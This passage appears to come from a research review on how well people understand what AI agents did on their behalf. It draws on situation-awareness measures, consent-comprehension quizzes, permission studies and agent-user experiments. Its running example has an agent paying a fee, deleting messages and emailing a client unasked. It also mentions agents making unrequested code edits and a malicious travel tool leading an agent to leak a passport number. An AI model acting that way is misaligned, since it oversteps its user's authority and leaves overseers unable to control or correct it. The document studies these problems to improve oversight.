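With ten seven-point scales, scores can range from −14 to 46. Suppose the user whose agent moved her trip to Wednesday fills in the form twice, once after reading the agent's short report and again after reading the whole trace. The ratings below are invented.

| Group | After the report | After the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 |
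| Supply | 5 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 20 | 5 + 5 + 4 + 6 = 20 |
| Understanding | 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 | 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 |
| SART score | 17 − (6 − 20) = 31 | 17 − (14 − 20) = 23 |

After reading the report, she thinks the trip is simple and feels well informed. She then sees the cancellation fee, the deleted messages and the email to her client in the trace, so she rates the situation as more complicated. Her score falls by eight points even though she knows more than before.

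The formula works better when workload and awareness move in opposite directions. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles. In a task like this, subtracting demand lowers the score as awareness falls. But delegating to an agent can lower both workload and awareness, so a user's SART score could rise as her knowledge falls.

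Self-ratings mostly agree poorly with scores on factual questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* summarises a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley in which some studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. SART scores were related to workload and confidence instead. In one study that recorded both accuracy and confidence on each probe, people with higher SART scores were more confident and less accurate. However, in a train-driving simulator, a rating scale designed for tasks in which little happens did correlate with SAGAT. This may matter for agents, because waiting for one to finish is often such a task.

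The instructors in the 1999 study also rated themselves highly, giving their awareness a 45 and their understanding a 44 on scales from 0 to 51. The two ratings were so closely correlated (0.88) that they measured nearly the same thing. In two other scenarios, the same instructors caught only about half of the planted errors, and their self-ratings did not predict who would catch more. Those who rated their understanding higher also tended to leave more work undone.

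We would expect this if people can rate only what they know about. To judge how complete her knowledge is, a user has to compare it with everything the agent did, but the agent's report includes only part of that. Her self-rating can reflect gaps she is aware of, such as not having opened the trace or not knowing which messages the agent deleted, but not a fee she has never heard of. Self-ratings also measure confidence, which matters because a user who believes she is fully informed has little reason to check.

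### Remembering a fact or knowing where it is

Suppose the user remembers almost nothing about the run but can find any fact in the agent's log within seconds. Whether she is aware of what the agent did depends on what awareness is, and human-factors researchers disagree about that.

Endsley treats awareness as knowledge in a person's head. The log could give the user awareness, but she has very little until she reads it, so a low SAGAT score would be correct. This view of awareness fits decisions that people make without checking. If a colleague asks her in the corridor whether she still has a room on Tuesday, she will answer from memory.

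Durso and colleagues count knowing where to find something as part of awareness in some cases. They argue that a controller need not memorise an aircraft's call sign but must be able to find it when it is time to speak to the pilot. This would explain why the experienced controllers in Endsley and Rodgers's study could do their job yet recalled so few aircraft speeds. On this view the user is well informed, and she would score well on SPAM.

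But SPAM also supplies the question. Controllers constantly need call signs and know it, while nothing may prompt the user to wonder about a cancellation fee. Being able to find any fact helps her with things she thinks to check, such as the new flight time, but much less with an action she did not expect, unless she happens to browse the log. Her speed may also depend on how well the log's search box works, in which case SPAM would partly be testing the software.

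Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues hold that awareness is distributed across a whole system of people and artefacts. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) draws on this theory to describe teams of people and AI. Members of such a system need compatible pictures of the situation, not identical ones, and each has to pass on the information others need in a form they can use.

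On the distributed view, the user's poor memory need not be a problem. The log contains the fee, and she only needs to learn of it in time to dispute it. Researchers would therefore study how information moves between the agent, the log and the user, rather than only quizzing the user. This is useful for finding out why she didn't know something. It becomes misleading if researchers count "the system was aware of the fee" as success when no person learned of it, because the user still has to pay the fee and explain the email to her client.

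Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In their view, people who use the concept name a failure and then treat the name as its cause. If the user arrives on Tuesday and has no room, an investigator might say she had lost situation awareness. But if the missing room is the only evidence for that, the diagnosis adds nothing. Bakdash and colleagues describe a related objection, that the supposed link between awareness and performance cannot be disproved. They argue that counting only significant results makes this problem worse.

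Factual questions avoid some of the circularity, because researchers can establish that the user doesn't know about the cancellation before it causes her any trouble. The objection applies more to the total score. Saying that she scored 60% for awareness explains less than saying that the agent's report omitted the cancellation, that the trace listed it, and that she did not open the trace. These details also show what the designer should change.

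For someone testing an agent's users, much of this dispute is about which result deserves the name. A study can separately record what a user remembers, how quickly she can find a fact, and whether she looks without a prompt. A study that records only how quickly she finds facts will overrate a user who never opens the log unless prompted.

### Shared awareness without oversight

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that a person and an agent can share awareness while the person loses real oversight. They use an agent's "awareness" to mean the information it has encoded, its representation of the task and its predictions. Theories of team awareness assume that teammates who perceive, understand and expect the same things can coordinate, and that repeated interaction brings their views closer together. Lou and colleagues doubt that these assumptions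 hold when an agent can revise its plans and priorities as it works.

They call the resulting problem "oversight decoupling". A supervisor sees coherent results and agrees with the agent about the state of the task, but cannot see that the agent now makes decisions differently. Their paper is a commentary and reports no experiment, so it helps to try the argument on particular cases.

Suppose the user has read the whole trace and knows everything the agent did to move her trip, but doesn't know that it has started to accept any fee below $200 without asking her. She and the agent have the same facts about this trip, but she has lost some oversight of the next one. This matches the argument, though it is also a gap in awareness as Endsley defines it. A researcher could expose it with a projection question, such as "What will the agent do if the next change costs $150?" Lou and colleagues themselves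 propose measuring "projection congruence", the degree to which a person and an AI system expect the same future and weigh competing goals the same way. By that measure, the user and the agent do not fully share awareness.

The argument is stronger if the user knows about the $200 rule and correctly predicts that the agent will pay the next fee, but cannot stop it, perhaps because the agent responds to emails overnight or the product has no spending limit. She would get full marks on any test of awareness despite having no control. Lou and colleagues recommend checkpoints at which a person must renew the agent's authority, for instance before it goes beyond the original task or commits resources irreversibly. Quizzing the user cannot establish whether the product has such checkpoints.

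An agent's behavior can also change after the test, because the provider updates the model or the agent stores new preferences in its memory. A user who predicted the agent's actions correctly on Monday could then be wrong by Friday without having forgotten anything. She and the agent would no longer share awareness, and Monday's test would not detect this.

The older research gives the general argument some indirect support. The controllers who did well only on questions about the present left the most work undone, and awareness accounts for only a modest part of performance across studies. But the people in these studies were mostly doing the task themselves, not supervising an agent whose way of working could change. A direct test would brief users until they could answer every question about a completed run, then change the agent's spending rule and record who predicts its next payment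 and who stops it.

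## Comprehension quizzes from consent research and app permissions

A user could know before an agent does anything whether it may pay a fee without asking. Aviation tests mostly leave out standing facts like this, but research on medical consent is largely about them. People who join a medical trial agree in advance to things that others will do. Medical researchers have quizzed people about the contents of consent forms since at least 1969, and software researchers later did the same with the permissions that phone apps request.

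### What a signature leaves open

A signature on a consent form records a person's decision to take part. It is much weaker evidence that she understood what she was agreeing to, since people can sign forms they have not read. In a Canadian study by Pope and colleagues, 18% of trial participants admitted that they had not fully read the information letter, according to *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021). *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists understanding and the decision separately among five elements of consent: nobody pressures the person, she is capable of deciding, the researchers tell her the relevant facts, she understands those facts and how they apply to her, and she then decides.

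Understanding matters in consent because consent is supposed to protect a person's right to choose. *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* discusses a common account of autonomy, in which people choose autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. On this account, a patient who believes that an experimental drug is the proven best treatment has not really chosen to join an experiment.

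Some researchers think this puts too much emphasis on comprehension. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, suggest that trust and honesty may matter more than comprehension to people who enter a trial on their doctor's recommendation. Similarly, someone might reasonably rely on a well-tested agent without knowing how it works. But this argument is about how much people need to understand, and measuring how much they do understand is still useful, if only to find out how much they are taking on trust.

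### A quiz and a self-rating side by side

The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) is a good model for testing an agent's users because it measures both what people know and what they think they know. A team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute published it in 2001 and used it to survey patients who had recently joined cancer trials there and at two affiliated hospitals.

The factual part has 20 questions on what US regulations require researchers to explain. Many are statements, such as that the trial treatment has been proven best for the patient's type of cancer, and the patient answers "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". The researchers combine the answers into a knowledge score from 0 to 100. In the second part, patients rate how well they understand 14 aspects of the trial, from 1 to 5. The researchers average these ratings and rescale the result so that all ones gives 0 and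 all fives gives 100.

Of the 287 patients who received the questionnaire, 207 returned it, typically 16 days after signing. 90% were satisfied with the process, and the median rating of their own understanding was 89.3, equivalent to an average answer of about 4.6 out of 5. The mean knowledge score was 77.8. The difference between the two scores does not measure overconfidence, because a patient who answers 4 out of 5, which converts to a score of 75, is not predicting that they would get 75% of the questions right. The correlation between the two scores was 0.25, too weak for a doctor to identify poorly informed patients by asking them how well they understood.

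The doctors and nurses who had obtained consent did no better at picking them out. Their ratings of each patient's understanding were only weakly related to the patient's knowledge score.

The mean score was 77.8, and nearly everyone (202 of 204) knew that they could have refused to take part. But most participants did not know two facts that distinguish a trial from ordinary care. Only 30% knew that the treatment had not been proven best, and only 26% knew that their trial used some non-standard treatments or procedures. Ethicists call the underlying mistake the therapeutic misconception, the belief that everything in a trial is there to benefit the patient.

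The "unsure" option was valuable. Of the patients, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment was proven to be the best, and 40% were unsure. A true-or-false quiz would have forced the unsure patients to guess, and about half of them would have looked well informed.

The survey also shows how hard it is to write an answer key for questions about meaning. The team sent the factual part to the clinicians and asked them to answer as a fully informed patient would. The 61 who replied averaged about 92, but only 46% agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to help future patients, the answer the team counted as correct. The team concluded that clinicians may share some of their patients' misconceptions. The low agreement may also be partly due to the statement itself, since four clinicians left questions blank and wrote that the answer depended on the context.

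Some patients also seem to have read two questions differently than intended. In trials that compared a new treatment with a standard one, patients who received the standard treatment were more likely to agree that all the treatments "in my clinical trial" were standard. They probably took this to mean their own treatment, and so lost marks despite being right about it. Correcting for this barely changed the overall results, but the team planned to reword the questions.

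A smaller study in Argentina found a similar mismatch between self-ratings and scores. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that 51.4% of its 105 rheumatology patients rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. The size of this gap depends on what score the researchers counted as "high".

### What people understand and what they miss

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of how well trial participants, or the parents of child participants, understood what they had agreed to. The table gives some of their estimates.

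| What participants understood or could do | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
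| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

People best understood that they were free to leave the trial and least understood how it worked. This makes sense, since many other arrangements also let people stop whenever they like. Randomisation is less familiar because patients expect a doctor to choose their treatment for a reason, not by chance. Users may have the same trouble with an agent that behaves unlike a human assistant, such as one that reads far more files than the task needs because it doesn't get tired.

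The ranking is approximate because studies asked about different elements, with questions of varying difficulty, and the intervals for the lower rows are wide. Across the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, the share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. In one study in Mali, 85% of urban participants and 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

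People can still answer incorrectly with the document in front of them. In an Italian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 60 neurology patients could look up their answers in the consent form. About 97% of those who found the relevant passage answered correctly about the trial's benefits, compared with about 35% of those who did not. An open-book score can therefore be low because readers did not find the right passage, even when that passage is clear.

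Tam and colleagues found no sign that understanding of any element had improved over 30 years, despite new guidelines and many attempts to write better forms. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, the data may be too noisy to show an improvement, or understanding may already be as high as it can go. The last explanation seems unlikely because some groups score above 90%, although those groups may have had easier questions.

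### Asking people to say it back

A patient who ticks "agree" next to a correct statement may only be recognising it. Teach-back checks for more than recognition by asking the patient to repeat a clinician's explanation in her own words, as if telling a relative. If she leaves something out or gets it wrong, the clinician explains that part again, usually in a different way, and repeats the process until her account is accurate. Clinicians usually present teach-back as a check on their own explanation, so that the patient does not feel examined. They also avoid asking "Do you understand?", because people tend to say yes.

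The figures from Tam and colleagues suggest why this can be worth the time. Participants who answered open-ended questions were less likely than those given closed questions to show that they understood the study's purpose, that it was voluntary or that they could withdraw, and less likely to name a risk. Tam and colleagues think that closed questions overestimate understanding, because people can pick from a few options without thinking the matter through. Open questions may underestimate it, since a person can understand that she may leave a trial and still explain it badly, particularly in a second language.

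Some researchers have put short checks of this kind into the consent conversation. In seven clinical studies, staff paused at five points in the form to ask a question, and explained again when the answer was inadequate. Many people gave at least one inadequate answer at first, and most gave adequate ones after the second explanation. This is encouraging for consent, but people gave the second answer right after being corrected, so it shows little about what they still knew during the trial.

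Teach-back also needs someone who can judge an open-ended answer on the spot. A nurse can do this for a patient, but a person who connects an agent to her mailbox at home usually has nobody to notice when she describes the agent's access incorrectly.

### Better understanding or practice at the quiz

Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 ways of improving consent tested in randomised trials. Understanding improved significantly with 5 of 16 video or computer presentations, 9 of 22 redesigned forms, 3 of 6 longer discussions and 1 of 3 quizzes with feedback. When the reviewers pooled the trials with usable data, longer discussions had a significant benefit, but they report its size as 0.53 standard deviations in the abstract and 1.03 in the results.

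Redesigned forms appeared to do even better, at 1.73 standard deviations, but most of that gain came from simulations. The gain was 2.23 standard deviations in eight trials where people only imagined joining a study, but 0.57 in three trials with real patients making real decisions, and the confidence interval for those three included zero. People in a simulation are asked to read the form and have little else to think about, so a clearer form is more likely to help them. Tests of a redesigned permission screen could easily overstate its benefit in the same way if researchers used only volunteers with a pretend mailbox.

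A much larger trial with real participants supports this caution. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* randomly assigned sites in START, an HIV treatment trial, to use a short form or the usual one. Among more than 4,000 participants, the median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 with both forms. The short form did not improve understanding, but it did not reduce it either, which is a reason to prefer it.

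Quizzing people and correcting their mistakes is the approach closest to a test for an agent's users, but the evidence for it is hard to interpret. In 2004 James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed the existing trials. All five that used quizzes reported higher scores, according to *Study needed on consent process*, a news article about their review. Flory and Emanuel gave this little weight because the researchers measured the effect with the same wording they had used in the training. A participant could memorise the answers without understanding them any better. True-or-false questions don't even require memorising, because once a participant learns that "true" is wrong, only one answer is left.

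Another weakness, as Nishimura and colleagues point out, is that many quiz studies retest only the people who fail the first quiz. Some of them failed because they misread a question or guessed badly, and would probably have done better on a second attempt even without an explanation. Nobody retests the people who passed by luck, so the average can only rise.

The three quiz interventions that Nishimura and colleagues accepted as properly randomised do not settle whether quizzing improves understanding or mostly teaches people the quiz. Two came from a study of patients with mental illness. Scores were 10 and 11 points higher with quizzing, but the comparisons had only 32 and 24 people, so the differences could have been due to chance. In the third, Taub and colleagues asked elderly volunteers to repeat a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong. These volunteers scored 89%, against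 69% for the comparison group, but the researchers found no significant benefit when they later checked what people had retained. This is consistent with the volunteers having mostly learned the quiz, but they may also have understood the material and then forgotten it.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask about the same fact with a different question. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) publishes a quiz for people who donate samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for later research. An expert panel chose its content in three rounds of voting, and the developers interviewed about 60 people to check that they understood each question as intended. In a national online survey that used the quiz, people who got an item wrong reread that part of the consent form and then answered a new item on the same topic. About a third still did not get full marks. Their failure is easier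 to interpret than a correct answer to a repeated question would have been.

A harder test would have people apply the fact to a case. Researchers could ask a patient who has learned the sentence "a computer will choose your treatment at random" what happens if her doctor thinks one of the two drugs would suit her better. If she answers that the doctor will make sure she gets it, she has memorised the sentence without understanding randomisation.

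### The permissions on an Android phone

The closest precedent in software is *Android Permissions*, a 2012 study of phone apps by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues. At that time, Android showed a screen before installation that listed what an app could do, such as read text messages or use the internet. The user could accept the whole list or not install the app. As with a consent form, nobody checked what people had understood before they agreed.

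Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. The survey included three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and 3% of respondents answered all three correctly. Answering all three correctly is a strict standard, because someone who missed one could still have known a good deal. Felt and colleagues noted that a minority of users both noticed the permissions and understood them reasonably well. But the permissions screen plainly did not inform most of the people who accepted it.

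The study measures attention and comprehension separately, which matters for deciding what to fix. Clearer wording helps someone who reads "read phone state and identity" without knowing what it covers, but not someone who never looks at the list. The survey and the laboratory gave the same figure for attention, 17%, so people may report fairly well whether they looked at something recently, even though the cancer patients were poor judges of how well they understood. With 25 people in the laboratory, though, the match could be partly luck.

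The figures describe a screen that was retired long ago. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that smartphones now mostly ask for permission when an app first needs something, such as the user's location. This gives people context for the decision, and *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises research showing that people's willingness to share depends on context. Run-time prompts are therefore an improvement, but they appear more often, which makes approval fatigue more likely.

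Agents make the number of permission prompts a much bigger problem, because one request can draw on many pieces of data. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a future personal assistant and to decide what it could share in various situations. People often allowed either more than the task needed or less. Their choices were consistent enough that a model could predict them with 85.1% accuracy, and Wu and colleagues propose letting such a model answer most prompts for the user.

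This could save people a lot of clicking. But the study measured people's choices, not whether they understood the consequences, and a model trained on those choices will reproduce any misunderstanding behind them. Removing the prompts would also take away a chance for attentive users to learn what their agents are doing.

### Three questions before the agent starts

Consent quizzes concern an arrangement that exists before anything happens, so among agents they suit capability knowledge. Suppose that the user in the trip example has connected her agent to her mailbox, a folder of bank statements and a payment account, and has left it free to act without asking. Before it starts, a researcher could give her these three items, the first two with the options "agree", "disagree" and "unsure":

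1. "The agent can open any bank statement in the folder, even if my request has nothing to do with my bank." (Agree.)
2. "If changing a booking costs money, the agent has to ask me before it pays." (Disagree.)
3. "Name one thing the agent could do while moving your trip that you could not undo afterwards." (For example, email the client or pay a non-refundable fee.)

The first item tests whether she knows that the agent's access is wider than her request. The second describes a safeguard she might well assume exists, just as the cancer patients assumed their treatment was proven. Its correct answer is "disagree", so a person who agrees with everything will not get full marks. The third is adapted from teach-back and requires her to name a risk herself, which trial participants found harder than most other parts of consent.

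The wording needs as much care as "my clinical trial" did. "Can" might mean that the software makes something possible or that the user has allowed it, and a person could answer the first item differently depending on which meaning she had in mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems themselves keep these two meanings separate. Researchers could find out which meaning people understood by asking a few of them to explain their answers aloud. Researchers can then take the correct answers from the account settings and confirm them by running the agent on a dummy account, which gives a more certain answer key than cancer researchers had for the purpose of a trial.

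If she gets the second item wrong, the researcher should explain the setting and then ask something new, such as what the agent will do if the airline charges $40 to change the flight. Repeating the original item would only show that she remembers being corrected.

The analogy with consent fails in one important way, which is that nobody writes down beforehand what an agent will do. A trial's researchers write a plan of what they will do to a patient, and an ethics board reviews it, so the quiz can cover the whole plan. As Wu and colleagues put it, permissions granted at installation rely on people knowing beforehand which resources an app will need, while an agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return during the run. In their example, a faulty or malicious travel tool might tell the agent to include the user's passport number in a booking, even for a domestic flight that does not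 require one. A user could know that the agent can read her files and send details to the airline without imagining that it would send her passport number when the flight didn't require it.

Adding questions would not solve this, because the number of possible combinations of data, tools and recipients grows much faster than the list of permissions. Ten kinds of data and ten possible recipients are only 20 facts to learn, but they allow 100 different disclosures. A quiz can sample these disclosures, but a user who answers every question correctly may still be surprised by one the quiz didn't cover.

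The timing differs too. A patient signs once for a trial that may last for years, and researchers can quiz her two weeks later about the same plan. An agent's user may connect a new account one day and forget about it by the time she sends a request that uses it. The best time for a capability quiz is probably when she connects an account, since Wu and colleagues think permissions granted in advance could still work for that step.

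## Experiments that quiz users on what an agent did

After an agent finishes a task, researchers can quiz its user on what it did. Programming suits this kind of test because researchers can check the user's answers line by line against the code the agent wrote.

### A website built with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students program a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Players placed two symbols per turn on a board of 25 squares and won by filling a whole row or column. A random half of the students worked with an agent that edited their files directly, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers did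 not tell the students that they would be asked questions afterward.

Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions without access to their code, except for snippets shown in some of the questions. In some questions, students picked out the function names and page elements that appeared in their code. In others, they saw two snippets that did the same thing and chose the one from their own code. The rest showed a piece of their code and asked what it was for, or what would happen if it changed.

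Each student's code was different, so the researchers could not write the quiz in advance. They sampled the right answers from the student's code and used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to write the wrong ones. If the code contained functions called "playTurn" and "setupLogic", for example, the wrong answers might be "endTurn" or "resetBoard". For the paired snippets, the model rewrote a real piece of code so that it still worked but differed in one respect, such as how it centred the page. For the remaining questions, it filled in templates that a web developer had reviewed.

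This is a promising way to question people about open-ended work, where someone would otherwise have to write new questions by hand for every run. The correct answers come from the code, so they do not depend on the agent's summary. When the researchers checked samples of the finished questions, they found few errors.

Wrong answers written by a model might be easy to spot, however, perhaps because they look tidier than the real ones. To check, the researchers gave 12 questions to two students who had never seen the code behind them. They got 38% right, while random guessing would give 50%. If both answered every question, that is about nine right answers out of 24, which is consistent with a true rate from 21% to 57%. The quiz was therefore not easy to guess, though such a small check could have missed a slight giveaway.

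The options may also have been easier for chatbot users to tell apart. Agent users chose between a snippet written by one model and another model's imitation of it, while chatbot users often chose between a student's code and a model's imitation, and could have picked whichever looked less machine-made. The researchers compared a few questions from each group and saw no difference in difficulty. Comparing outsiders' scores on questions from both groups would be a stronger check.

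### What the agent's users knew

The agent's users finished sooner and produced more accurate websites, but they knew less about their code.

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

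Across the whole quiz, chatbot users outscored agent users by more than 0.8 standard deviations on average (a Cohen's d above 0.80). With a gap that large, an average chatbot user would outscore almost four in five agent users. On the paired snippets, agent users did only slightly better than chance.

The two groups did equally well on the questions about changes to the code. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation is doubtful, since both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. Students may instead have worked out the answers from the displayed code and their general knowledge of web programming, without needing to know their own project. But the questions about what a piece of code was for also displayed the code, and agent users did much worse on those.

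Among students who used an agent, those who had done badly on an earlier test of web skills submitted websites about as accurate as everyone else's but scored lower on the quiz. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished websites could not have told which students understood them less well.

Everyone then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own website with only the chatbot to help: coloured symbols, a reset button and a win for holding all four corners. The groups did about equally well. The agent's users did an estimated 4 percentage points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

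Balepur and colleagues explain this result as two effects that roughly cancel out. The agent's users started from a more complete website, which the researchers' statistical model links to a gain of 18 points, but they understood it less, which the model links to a loss of 20 points. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomized only which tool students used. Students who understood their code well may also have been better at extending it for other reasons, which a short test of web skills would not fully capture. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that the agent reduced students' knowledge than that the lost knowledge made later work harder.

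### Copied prompts and accepted edits

Some ways of using the agent were associated with lower quiz scores. About 79% of prompts copied the task's requirements. Students who copied requirements at least once averaged 65%, while those who put a requirement into programming terms at least once averaged 74%. The six students who sometimes accepted the agent's edits automatically, by sending another prompt without reviewing them, averaged 62%. The seven who sometimes accepted changes file by file averaged 78%.

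These comparisons are weak evidence that the habits themselves matter. The groups overlap, and 25 of the 27 agent users copied a requirement at least once. The students who reviewed individual files also already had better web skills. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for those skills, but students who care more about the code may be more likely both to review it and to remember it. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%, perhaps because people ask for explanations when they are lost. An experiment could settle this by requiring a randomly chosen half of users to review each file.

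The students judged their own understanding fairly well, unlike the cancer patients in the consent research. Their ratings of their understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in quiz scores. They may have had an unusually clear cue, since they knew whether they had written the code themselves. Agent users recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent for future tasks.

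### Delegation and what came with it

Students were randomly assigned their tools, so the difference in tools very probably caused the gap in knowledge. The reason is less clear. The agent's users wrote less of the code, but they also spent less time on it and ended up with longer programs, averaging about 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83, and people might remember less of a longer program. The gap remained after adjusting for how complete the websites were. A cleaner test of delegation would hold both the code and the time constant. Researchers could give some students a finished program to study for as long as other students had spent writing it.

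The students also stayed at the screen and sent the agent about six prompts each. The experiment therefore tested people who handed over the writing but remained involved. The user in the trip example sent one request and went into a meeting, so she would probably know even less.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) added a comparison with code that people had never seen. Each of the 35 participants solved one small programming task by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then put small faults into programs for all three tasks and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written, 80% in the code they had produced with the chatbot and 66.9% in the third program, which they had not seen before. They therefore knew the chatbot-assisted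 code less well than the code they had written by hand, but better than the unseen code.

Participants also said how they had found each fault. They attributed 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code to remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code. Writing something seems to help people remember it well enough to notice when it has changed. However, each task was only a single function, and the chatbot returned code for participants to use themselves. If an agent worked through many files for an hour, its user's knowledge of the code could be much closer to a stranger's.

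Passing tests is not a reliable sign that a programmer understands the code. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers used GitHub's Copilot assistant to work on an existing codebase. Copilot improved their performance on the task but not their comprehension. One participant passed all 13 tests of the new code but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

Other researchers have studied whether people learn a skill while AI helps them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Learning a skill is different from knowing what an agent did, because an expert may have nothing to learn from a job and still need to know what the agent did.

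### The code and the run

Knowing the code is only part of knowing what an agent did. In the website task, the agent had little to do besides edit three files, so the finished code showed most of its work. On a longer job, an agent may also read private files (such as one containing passwords), install software, delete things or send data to a server, and the finished code may not show any of this.

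The quiz also covered only the parts of the code that the task required, so a student could have scored full marks without noticing unrequested changes. One student's agent added styling that nobody had asked for, and another student complained that the agent changed code in unexpected places. These are small cases of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond its assigned task.

*AgentGUI* quizzed eight people on what an agent did during recorded runs. There were four runs, two in which the agent trained an image classifier and two in which it improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions. Each run had 14 or 15 questions about what the agent did overall, how long each part took, which files it produced, what commands it ran and what went wrong. Each participant answered questions about one run in AgentGUI and another in an existing tool, the Hermes Dashboard. Both tools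 displayed the same kinds of information, and the study balanced the order in which participants used them.

Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, taking an average of 90 seconds per question, and 80% with the dashboard, taking 145 seconds. They had the record in front of them throughout, and the quiz included directions on where in the interface to look. The scores therefore measure how well participants could look up answers with directions, not what they remembered or whether they would have thought to ask the questions.

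Looking up answers also takes time. At 90 seconds per question, 15 questions take more than 22 minutes, and few people would spend that long checking an errand their agent finished in six minutes.

Eight participants are too few to estimate the size of the benefit precisely. The researchers tested each difference by comparing it with the differences they would get by randomly swapping the two tools' labels for each participant. With eight people there are only 256 ways to do this, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008. The speed result (p = 0.023) is therefore fairly good evidence that these people were faster with AgentGUI on these runs. The accuracy result (p = 0.031) depends more on one person, who scored 50% with the dashboard. The other seven averaged about 84% with it, and using that average would reduce the gap from 13 points to roughly nine.

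Only two people used each tool for any one run, so a single confusing run or careful reader could also shift the averages. The participants were fairly similar to one another and the runs were technical, so the study cannot show whether AgentGUI would help someone with no programming experience find out what an agent did in her mailbox.

### Explaining what the agent did

Factual questions cue people to think about specific things. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, avoided this by asking 16 people to "explain what the agent did and why". Each person used two versions of a spreadsheet agent on financial tasks and gave an explanation after each. The basic version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The other, PISTA, paused at each significant step, showed the formula it had used and explained the step, so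 that people could question or correct it before the agent continued.

The researchers scored each explanation by counting the passages that did any of the following:

- named a step the agent took or its result
- explained how a change came about
- mentioned a particular formula or piece of logic
- identified where the agent went wrong
- specified a column, cell or value.

The explanations averaged 4.38 such passages with PISTA and 2.94 with the basic version (p = 0.015). People who had used the basic version talked mainly about errors, while those who had used PISTA said more about steps and formulas. They completed about the same share of the task with each, 53% and 50%. Sessions with PISTA turned up slightly more problems on average (2.12 compared with 1.75), but this count includes problems the tool itself flagged.

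The main weakness is that the score counts details, and Sabouri and colleagues do not describe checking whether those details were true. Suppose the user in the trip example says, "The agent cancelled the hotel because the client turned down Tuesday." Under a similar scheme, she would get credit for naming a step and giving a reason, although the reason is false. PISTA had also just shown its users formulas and explanations, some of which they may have repeated without understanding. The higher count shows that people had more to say about the agent's work, which probably indicates better understanding but does not prove it.

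Researchers could fix this by checking each statement against the agent's log and counting true and false ones separately. Even then, omissions would be hard to interpret. A user who doesn't mention the fee may not know about it, or may not think it worth mentioning.

### Who had the idea

People who work with AI may remember the result but forget who contributed what. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 184 people. Participants thought of short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped them with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, in a test they hadn't been told to expect, they saw 40 of these sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI help,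 and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI help.

People recognised 86.9% of their own sentences, but they claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. They found it much harder to remember where an idea had come from when AI had helped with only one of the two stages.

| Who produced the idea and the sentence | Idea's source correct | Average confidence (0–100) |
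|---|---|---|
| Person alone for both | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| Idea with AI, sentence alone | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Idea alone, sentence with AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI help with both | 79.3% | 78.9 |

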